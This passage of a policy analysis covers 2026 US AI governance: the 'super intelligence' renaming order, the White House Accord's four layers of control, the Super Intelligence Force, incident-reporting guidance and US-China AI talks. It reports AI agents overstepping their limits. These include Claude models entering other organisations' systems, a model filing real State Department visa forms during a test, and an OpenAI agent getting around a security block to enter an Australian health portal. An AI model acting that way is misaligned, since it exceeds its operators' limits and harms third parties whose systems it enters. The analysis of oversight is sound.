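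The renaming therefore doesn't show whether officials expect superintelligence. If anything, it makes the subject harder to discuss, because an official who wants to warn about systems far beyond human ability now needs another word for them. But Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a proper definition for Congress within 60 days, and a narrower one could restore the distinction between those systems and other AI.

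Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), saw a political motive in the order, describing it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing is consistent with that reading, as is Trump's own explanation, which was about how the technology sounds to the public.

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, did not sign.

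The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
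2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model under test broke into another company's server, the first layer should stop the intrusion, or at least detect it. If the monitoring failed, the internal team should find out why. The auditor should catch an internal team that is not doing its job, and the board committee should hear about all of this from people who are independent of one another. Banks organise their risk controls similarly.

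The Accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. It also includes alignment, so companies are asked to watch for models pursuing goals they did not intend. Three signatories had already disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

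But the four layers contain no common standard for how dangerous a model may be. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as designed without checking whether the design is good enough. Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Accord could bring in auditors before then, but under it a company that fails to hire one faces no penalty.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but they disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day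 of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took it as proof that companies were now taking responsibility for safety.

A *New York Times* report published the same day, which Basu summarises, weakens Sacks's case. It found that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff had noticed the danger, so better monitoring alone would not have solved the problem. The board committee and the outside auditor would be more useful in such a case, provided executives could not disregard them too.

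### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Four officials lead it:

| Official | Government post | Work on the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; helps to run a working group on the Accord |
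| Emil Michael | Pentagon undersecretary for research and engineering | Vice chair; designs the system for reporting incidents |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Joint leader |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Joint leader |

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The choice of leaders reflects a national security framing, since an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official hold the two most important roles. Yet Trump said the task force's purpose was to keep America ahead of the world in super intelligence, while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. The task force must report on both the risks and the opportunities of AI (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, Deccan Chronicle,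 2026).

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report on risk from the president's council of science and technology advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
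- "model control and accountability"

The third subject could bring loss of control into mainstream federal policy. The 2025 action plan treated loss of control mainly as a research problem for the Pentagon. But the subject's heading is vague enough that the advisers could write mostly about liability for chatbot mistakes.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the Accord. Companies have until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Accord is still not binding, but the deadlines make it much easier to see which companies have kept their promises.

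### Reporting incidents

The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

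In response, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is designing a process for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure) published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance recommends ten voluntary practices, including monitoring AI agents, checking that the monitors work, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government.

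The guidance also defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. If a criminal tricked an agent into robbing a bank, that would not be a control incident. The visa applications probably would be one, because the model went beyond its task without anybody telling it to.

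This definition covers far more than the state laws do. California requires a report only if an incident causes serious harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A few incomplete visa forms would almost certainly not qualify. The federal guidance asks companies to report much earlier warning signs, but California can fine a large developer that fails to report.

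It also fills a gap in the administration's security framing, which barely covered models that exceed their instructions without an adversary behind them. By October the NSA had helped write guidance on this situation. The agencies still treated it much like a data breach, which the company contains, investigates and recovers from. That approach suits "deviation" or at worst "bounded" loss of control, which people can still end, but recovery practices would be little help to a company that could no longer shut its model down.

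By mid-November the task force was also urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Aviation regulators have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, because a regulator learns little if everyone who reports gets punished. The case for protecting AI companies in the same way is weaker if they can use a report to escape responsibility for serious negligence.

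The White House was also getting closer to the government's AI testers. The former AI Safety Institute had been renamed for the second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), says the arrangement raised concerns about independence. Direct access to the White House could help testers get a quick response to a dangerous result, but it could also make it harder for them to publish results that embarrassed a company the president favoured.

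### Concern about severe risk, or promotion of the industry

Federal concern about severe risk had arguably returned, now framed as a matter of security. By October 2026, all three dangers in Biden's definition (weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control) had reappeared in federal documents, in the science advisers' assignment and the guidance on control incidents. The suspension of access to Anthropic's model suggests that officials took at least the cyber risk seriously enough to disrupt an American company's business.

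The other reading is that the White House was promoting the industry and letting it regulate itself. Officials usually described their work in roughly these terms. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Trump the "most forward leaning President on innovation in American history". Basu describes the Accord as formal self-regulation, with terms that amounted to telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) goes further and argues that treating technological leadership as a security matter lets the administration portray any slowdown as dangerous.

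Truthdig describes the argument correctly, and Trump made it himself in Dallas. But its account does not explain why an administration interested only in promotion would have its intelligence agencies test American models, or demand reports that make American companies look careless. More likely, officials worry about some severe risks, mainly those they have already seen in a milder form, and want to reduce them without slowing the industry down. When the two aims conflicted over the length of the June review, companies got most of what they wanted.

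Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require work with the government and other groups. In an interview with The Information, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers if AI companies did not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Export controls could cut a company off from foreign customers, which would hurt it far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

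Threats make the arrangement less voluntary than it looks, but they are a poor substitute for rules because a company cannot tell in advance what would count as failing to cooperate, and it has a reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety. The auditors that companies are supposed to hire by the end of December may provide the first real test of the arrangement. If an auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the Accord calls for the company to fix them, but no federal rule requires it to hold back the model in the meantime.

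## Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023–2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They did not agree to limit the development or release of models. Over the same period, the United States repeatedly restricted the chips that Chinese companies could buy to train frontier models, and Chinese officials complained about the restrictions at the first formal talks on AI.

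### Biden and Xi

President Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House said both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. The leaders did not announce a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, which news reports had predicted. They restored contacts between their armed forces, many of which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

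The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of their AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the American account, officials compared approaches to AI safety and risk management, and the US side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the UN to be the main forum for AI governance.

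These complaints reflect a disagreement about which harm matters most, and comparing safety tests does not resolve it. Chip controls are a precaution if the main danger is what a hostile government could do with a powerful model, but they are themselves the harm if the main danger is exclusion from the technology.

The Biden administration never held a second round of AI talks with China. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

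Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. This was the first time the two governments had agreed on a specific limit on the use of AI. It required no new commitment from Washington, since the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022. There was also no public sign that China planned to hand the decision to AI.

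The statement covers the decision but not the information it is based on. An AI system could misread radar data and wrongly warn a president of incoming missiles, and a human would still decide whether to retaliate. A case CNN reported in September 2026 illustrates the problem, though it did not involve nuclear weapons. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and the military began preparing to board the ship. An officer rechecked the report and found the mistake in time.

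### The Beijing and Washington summits

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, but that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. The lead may have been small, since a Commerce Department analysis cited by Axios put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

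AI was not prominent in the public record of the visit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology. But CCTV dates the agreement to hold new AI talks to this visit.

Those talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced that officials had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry left out the Geneva talks, presumably because it was counting only those held under the trade mechanism. American diplomats and national security staff had gone to Geneva, whereas Bessent led the US side in the new talks. Asked by a reporter on 8 October when the new dialogue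 would meet, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

Xi then came to Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September. The American account of the results, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), differs in small ways from the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

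| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

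The two governments established the same dialogue under different names, since the Chinese text did not use the new American name for AI. Xi may have agreed to the name in conversation without his officials adopting it, or the White House may have overstated what he said.

AI was seventh of the eight results on China's list, after trade and drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

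### An alarm without a definition

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. In the talks before the summit, American officials had proposed a system for incidents that threatened national security. Bessent had also mentioned runaway AI agents as a major risk on which the two sides should reach a common understanding, according to Sing Tao Daily (2026). These descriptions cover slightly different events, because an agent could run out of control without threatening national security.

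CCTV reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got around a security block and entered a government health agency's data portal. OpenAI did not notice until August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese investigators might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence operation. A prompt warning from Washington could have helped, but Washington could not have sent one before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. A channel between governments therefore depends on companies detecting incidents and reporting them to their own governments.

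Both countries already have definitions they could build on, in the American guidance on "SI control incidents" and China's emergency guide for generative AI, but neither would work unchanged. The American definition would probably include the visa forms that an Anthropic model submitted by mistake, and few officials would want to alert Beijing urgently about an incident like that.

A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better model for what is missing from the channel than the hotline they opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, which people often compare to the channel. The agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Officials on both sides knew roughly what they had to report and did not have to explain how their weapons worked.

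A channel is also useful only if someone answers it. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the AI channel was already running by early October. But on 17 November there was still no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

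### Whether the November exchange took place

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed three aims for the November talks in its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"). The first was a shared classification of risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. The third was to let more countries be heard in the discussion.

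Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already rejected anything like the third aim. After the September summit, he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His position would allow two governments to exchange warnings and perhaps agree on definitions, but not to turn the results into rules for everyone. China has wanted something close to such rules from the UN since Geneva.

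Bessent set out a narrower agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue, which was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings.

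The two presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no session of the AI dialogue. At the wider summit that day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

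The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

He also described it in two different ways, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military actions. Some warships already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would often react too slowly. The first wording would forbid using them that way, but the second would not. Without a written text, it is hard to know what either president accepted, or whether the agreement goes much beyond the Lima statement in practice.

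The leaders' discussion may have been the promised exchange, which is roughly how the Korea Times had interpreted the American text in September. There is no clear public evidence that officials held a separate session in November, and a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government had published a shared definition of an incident or any testing practices from the talks. The only new result that month was therefore an oral agreement that one side had announced.

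### Two arguments for chip controls

The Commerce Department introduced broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Its main argument was that China's armed forces could use the chips to design weapons, plan operations and analyse intelligence.

The argument from frontier risk supports a similar policy for a different reason. Training a very dangerous model takes a large number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so controlling the chips limits how many developers can build such models. Fewer developers are easier to monitor, and those in the lead can spend more time on safety. Biden's January 2025 export rule relied on both arguments. It restricted access to the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, partly because such models might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

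People could therefore support the same controls for different reasons. A general who doubted that AI could escape human control might want to keep the best chips out of China, and so might a researcher whose main fear was losing that control. Axios reports that Anthropic argued in May 2026 for stricter export controls and protection against Chinese theft of American technology, to strengthen the American lead. Bessent combined the arguments in November, when he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

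Under the military argument, a longer lead is good in itself, but under the frontier-risk argument it helps only if the leading developers use some of it to be careful. Trump has treated the lead as something to protect rather than use in this way. The controls have also become partly commercial. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Neither argument provides a reason to think that taking a share of the revenue would make a dangerous sale safer.

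By the time of the Beijing summit, the United States had eased some restrictions on chips such as the H200, and China had suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Each government could hurt the other's industry, which gave both a reason to hold back.

New controls have nevertheless often come shortly before or after meetings between the leaders. The Commerce Department tightened its rules four weeks before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, and again 16 days after they met in Lima. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies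 rent in data centres abroad. The same day, *Qiushi* published its essay warning about human survival and attacking American export controls.

It is hard to measure how much the controls damaged trust. They did not stop Xi from meeting Biden or Trump, and China kept asking for talks on AI risk. But they gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to suspect that American warnings about dangerous models were also an excuse to hold China back. That suspicion is partly correct, since American officials have openly said they want to stay ahead. Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of an American proposal to limit training by both countries, even if Washington made it sincerely.

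Bessent's claim that the American lead made talks possible is plausible but not well supported. China had joined the Geneva talks in 2024 and has publicly called for cooperation on AI risk since then. Any leverage from chips may also be shrinking. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips while they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

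Chips remained a sensitive subject in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the allegations. Analysts told CNA that the latest chip curbs and political changes in Washington could test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

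### Shared dangers and costly remedies

Geoffrey Hinton argued for optimism in an appearance on CCTV. He said the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything in the 1950s but could cooperate to prevent a global nuclear war because neither wanted one. Likewise, he said, no country wants AI to take over. The *GCSP* analysis that found the United States and China agreeing on AI's deadliest risks makes a similar argument.

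A shared danger gives both governments a reason to negotiate, but each must also find the proposed remedy acceptable. Suppose American developers lead by eight months, and both governments agree to stop training more powerful models for six. If China secretly continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink to two months, and if the United States did so, it would grow to 14. Each government would therefore have to trust the other or inspect its data centres. Sharing a warning about a runaway AI agent, by contrast, would do little to change either country's position in the race.

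On this account, governments should find it easiest to agree on measures that cost little and do not need much checking, however serious the danger:

| Proposal | Effect on the competition | Need for inspection | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Very small | High in principle, but neither side seems tempted to cheat | Agreed in 2024 |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Small, though a warning may embarrass a company or reveal a weakness | Moderate, since a government could stay silent | Agreed in principle, without a definition |
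| Exchange of testing methods | Moderate, since tests can reveal what a model can do | Low | Expected by Bessent, no published result |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Small or large, depending on which decisions count | High | Announced only by the American side |
| Limits on training powerful models | Large | Very high | No agreement |
| Removal of American chip controls | Large | Low | Some controls eased, others tightened |

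The record broadly fits this explanation, but it is a weak test because there have been only a few agreements, and governments might have signed them because they required so little. The Trump administration might also reject the broad global rules Beijing wants even if they imposed little burden and were easy to check, because it objects in principle to international authority over AI.

China's suspension of the nuclear arms control talks in 2024 is evidence against Hinton's optimism, because a dispute over Taiwan was enough to stop them even though nuclear war is about as clear a shared danger as there is. Yet in September the two governments agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, although tariffs are at the centre of their economic rivalry. Customs officers can count imports, and either side can restore a tariff if the other cheats. Rivals can evidently agree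 on costly measures if they can check compliance and retaliate. Ways to verify how much computing power a developer uses are therefore more important for an agreement on frontier AI than further statements about human control.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Abiri suggests that the AI dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires some assessments before launch, but a common requirement would have to place obligations on American companies that Trump's administration has so far refused to impose.

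## What comparisons of policy texts have found

Researchers have tested parts of the common description by comparing policy texts. Some collected officials' statements, others coded documents line by line, and one recent project used a language model to sort hundreds of documents by type of risk. Warnings about extreme risk appear in both American and Chinese texts, but loss of control rarely appears in US federal documents. The comparisons are much better at describing what governments write than at explaining why.

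### Extreme risk in American and Chinese texts

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by policymakers and leading experts in both countries. For China, they began by searching for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"), which led them to terms such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They searched for US statements in a similar way. In both countries they found people worried about intelligence explosions and about AI escaping human control. Computer scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. In Washington, Representative Don Beyer said that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity.

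This result partly follows from the method. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so even a senior official who dismissed the idea would probably not appear in their collection. They say that their search was not systematic. Their collection shows that the concern existed in both countries in 2024, but not how common it was in either.

The sources of the quotations also matter. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, three come from one technical standard, four from academics and none from a political leader. The five American ones include Senate testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and by Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

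Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They coded 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed, then graded how closely the two countries agreed on each. Agreement was strong on transparency for users and on reliability, moderate on bias and on dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. Two researchers graded each case independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members coded the passages.

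American and Chinese documents had some large differences on dangerous capabilities, despite the "moderate" grade. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons. But CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents also contained much more than Chinese ones about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

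Both studies are already dated. Of the 189 American passages that Siddiqui and colleagues coded, 161 came from executive-branch documents, above all President Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. Wasil and Durgin noted that China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute, but a Chinese counterpart appeared in February 2025. China's governance framework has since made preventing loss of control a principle, although the country's binding rules do not yet reflect this. A repeat of these studies today would probably find more Chinese concern about loss of control. The American result would depend heavily on the month, since federal documents contained little about loss of control in mid-2025 and much more by October 2026.

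### Counting risks

Al-Maamari compared the EU, the United States, Britain and China on five criteria, including adaptability and transparency, using laws, academic literature, industry papers and interviews. The study describes regulation as structured and binding in the EU, decentralised in the United States, sector by sector in Britain, and centralised in China. Its examples are uses such as medical diagnosis and facial recognition, so it has little bearing on which governments worry about extinction. Since then, three American states have passed frontier AI laws, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI that provided much of its approach's structure.

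*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists the risks named in eight government policies: two from the EU, five from China and, for the United States, only Biden's executive order. "Disrupting social order" appeared only in the Chinese texts, which fits the common description of China's priorities. But the category found only in the American order was not existential risk but harm to workers, such as worse jobs and undue surveillance.

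The study also found 23 kinds of risk in the EU's texts, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven of them. The others were in explanatory passages that are not legally binding. That count predates the Code of Practice, and the study's totals should be treated with some care because it lists 20 categories for the American order in one place and 16 in another.

The largest count uses AGORA, the database of AI policy documents. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. For each of 24 types of risk, a language model had judged whether a document ignored it, mentioned it briefly or described measures against it in detail. These are some of the results:

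| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competition that encourages unsafe development | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
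| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |

The last row, the category closest to loss of control, has 38 documents, the same number as mention environmental harm. Weapons and mass harm appear about three times as often, and the documents that mention them are more likely to describe detailed measures. The categories overlap, so adding up the shares would count some documents twice. Even so, existential risk was clearly not the risk that federal documents mentioned most.

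Volume is a crude measure, though. It gives Biden's order the same weight as a section on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting law, and it includes bills that never passed. The figures also stop before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington and before the orders and agreements of 2026.

The classifications are uncertain. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project chose its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which leads the project, warns that the model tends to classify a risk as covered when a document merely uses governance language. If it made that mistake here, the true number for conflicting goals is below 38. An earlier version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* had to disregard its result for "governance failure" because the model had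 misapplied the category.

AGORA cannot provide a fair comparison with the EU or China because most of the more than 1,000 documents in its current map are American, and many are federal proposals. A low number of Chinese documents on loss of control might only mean that the database contains few Chinese documents. To compare the share of documents on a topic, researchers would need to collect texts from each jurisdiction by the same rules and separate binding laws from proposals and guidance.

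### Translation and who counts as American

Wasil and Durgin call China's 2024 standard for generative AI "security requirements", while Siddiqui and colleagues call it "safety requirements". "Security" and "safety" are both translations of *anquan*. A count of the English word "safety" would find the document only under the second name, a problem that reading the Chinese originals avoids.

The label "American" is equally ambiguous, since it can refer to companies or the government. Siddiqui and colleagues report that concern about AI's powers of persuasion was widespread in the United States and limited in China. Their American evidence came from OpenAI and other developers, and the dangerous capabilities listed in Biden's executive order did not include persuasion, so the finding does not represent the US government's position. They had good reason to include companies, which influence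 policy and often apply rules before anyone else does. The study left out state and provincial policies, so the same method would miss California's SB 53 today.

### Convergence on published safety frameworks

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. The frameworks differ much more on which models and harms to cover, and the EU covers more of both.

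In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, with the same core measures for frontier developers. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

One possible explanation is the "Brussels effect", in which the EU's rules spread because companies want access to its market. CSIS thinks the American and European rules developed together, and points instead to people who worked on several of the texts. Bengio, for example, had supported SB 1047, and began leading his group on the EU's Code soon after the bill was vetoed. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report that preceded SB 53. Some of the campaign groups involved also shared funders.

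Zhang and colleagues describe the process differently, with jurisdictions "independently reaching similar conclusions". Agreement among governments that worked separately would be some evidence that their conclusions were right, but it is weaker evidence if the same people carried those conclusions from one government to the next. CSIS's account is more convincing for Europe and the American states, because it names those people and shows when they were involved.

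CSIS's finding is limited by its choice of texts. All nine frameworks concern frontier models, so the people who wrote them had already accepted that such models need special treatment, and none of the frameworks is Chinese. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to China, but mainly as a recommendation, because Chinese developers' frameworks remain voluntary. Similar documents also do not guarantee good practice. CSIS cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for risk management.

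### Other explanations for the rules

A government's interests may depend on whether it has frontier developers. Countries without them have more reason to ask for access to AI than for tests of it. African strategies fit this account. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* finds that they consistently emphasise development, while their attention to safety is uneven and mostly concerns near-term risks. Nigeria, for instance, connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy. But having developers can lead a government either to oppose regulation or to adopt it. France and Germany opposed binding EU rules partly to protect their own developers, whereas California, where several of the largest are based, passed the first frontier safety law in the United States.

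Legal traditions also matter. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how concepts such as safety connect to other terms in official texts from 2023 to 2025. It concludes that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of state and society. On this view, EU officials choose conformity assessments because EU law already has thousands of pages about them. Legal tradition explains the form of the rules well but sudden changes poorly, since the US tradition was the same before and after Trump revoked Biden's order.

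Elections explain that change better, but they don't explain everything that followed. The Trump administration kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. In California, the same governor vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another a year later.

Lobbying probably accounts for much of the difference between those two bills. CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. After SB 53 passed, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it, and CSIS suggests this was a "lock-in effect". But SB 53 was the first of these bills to cover loss of control. California's legislators widened the list of risks while weakening developers' duties, so industry pressure seems to explain the strictness of the duties better than the choice of risks.

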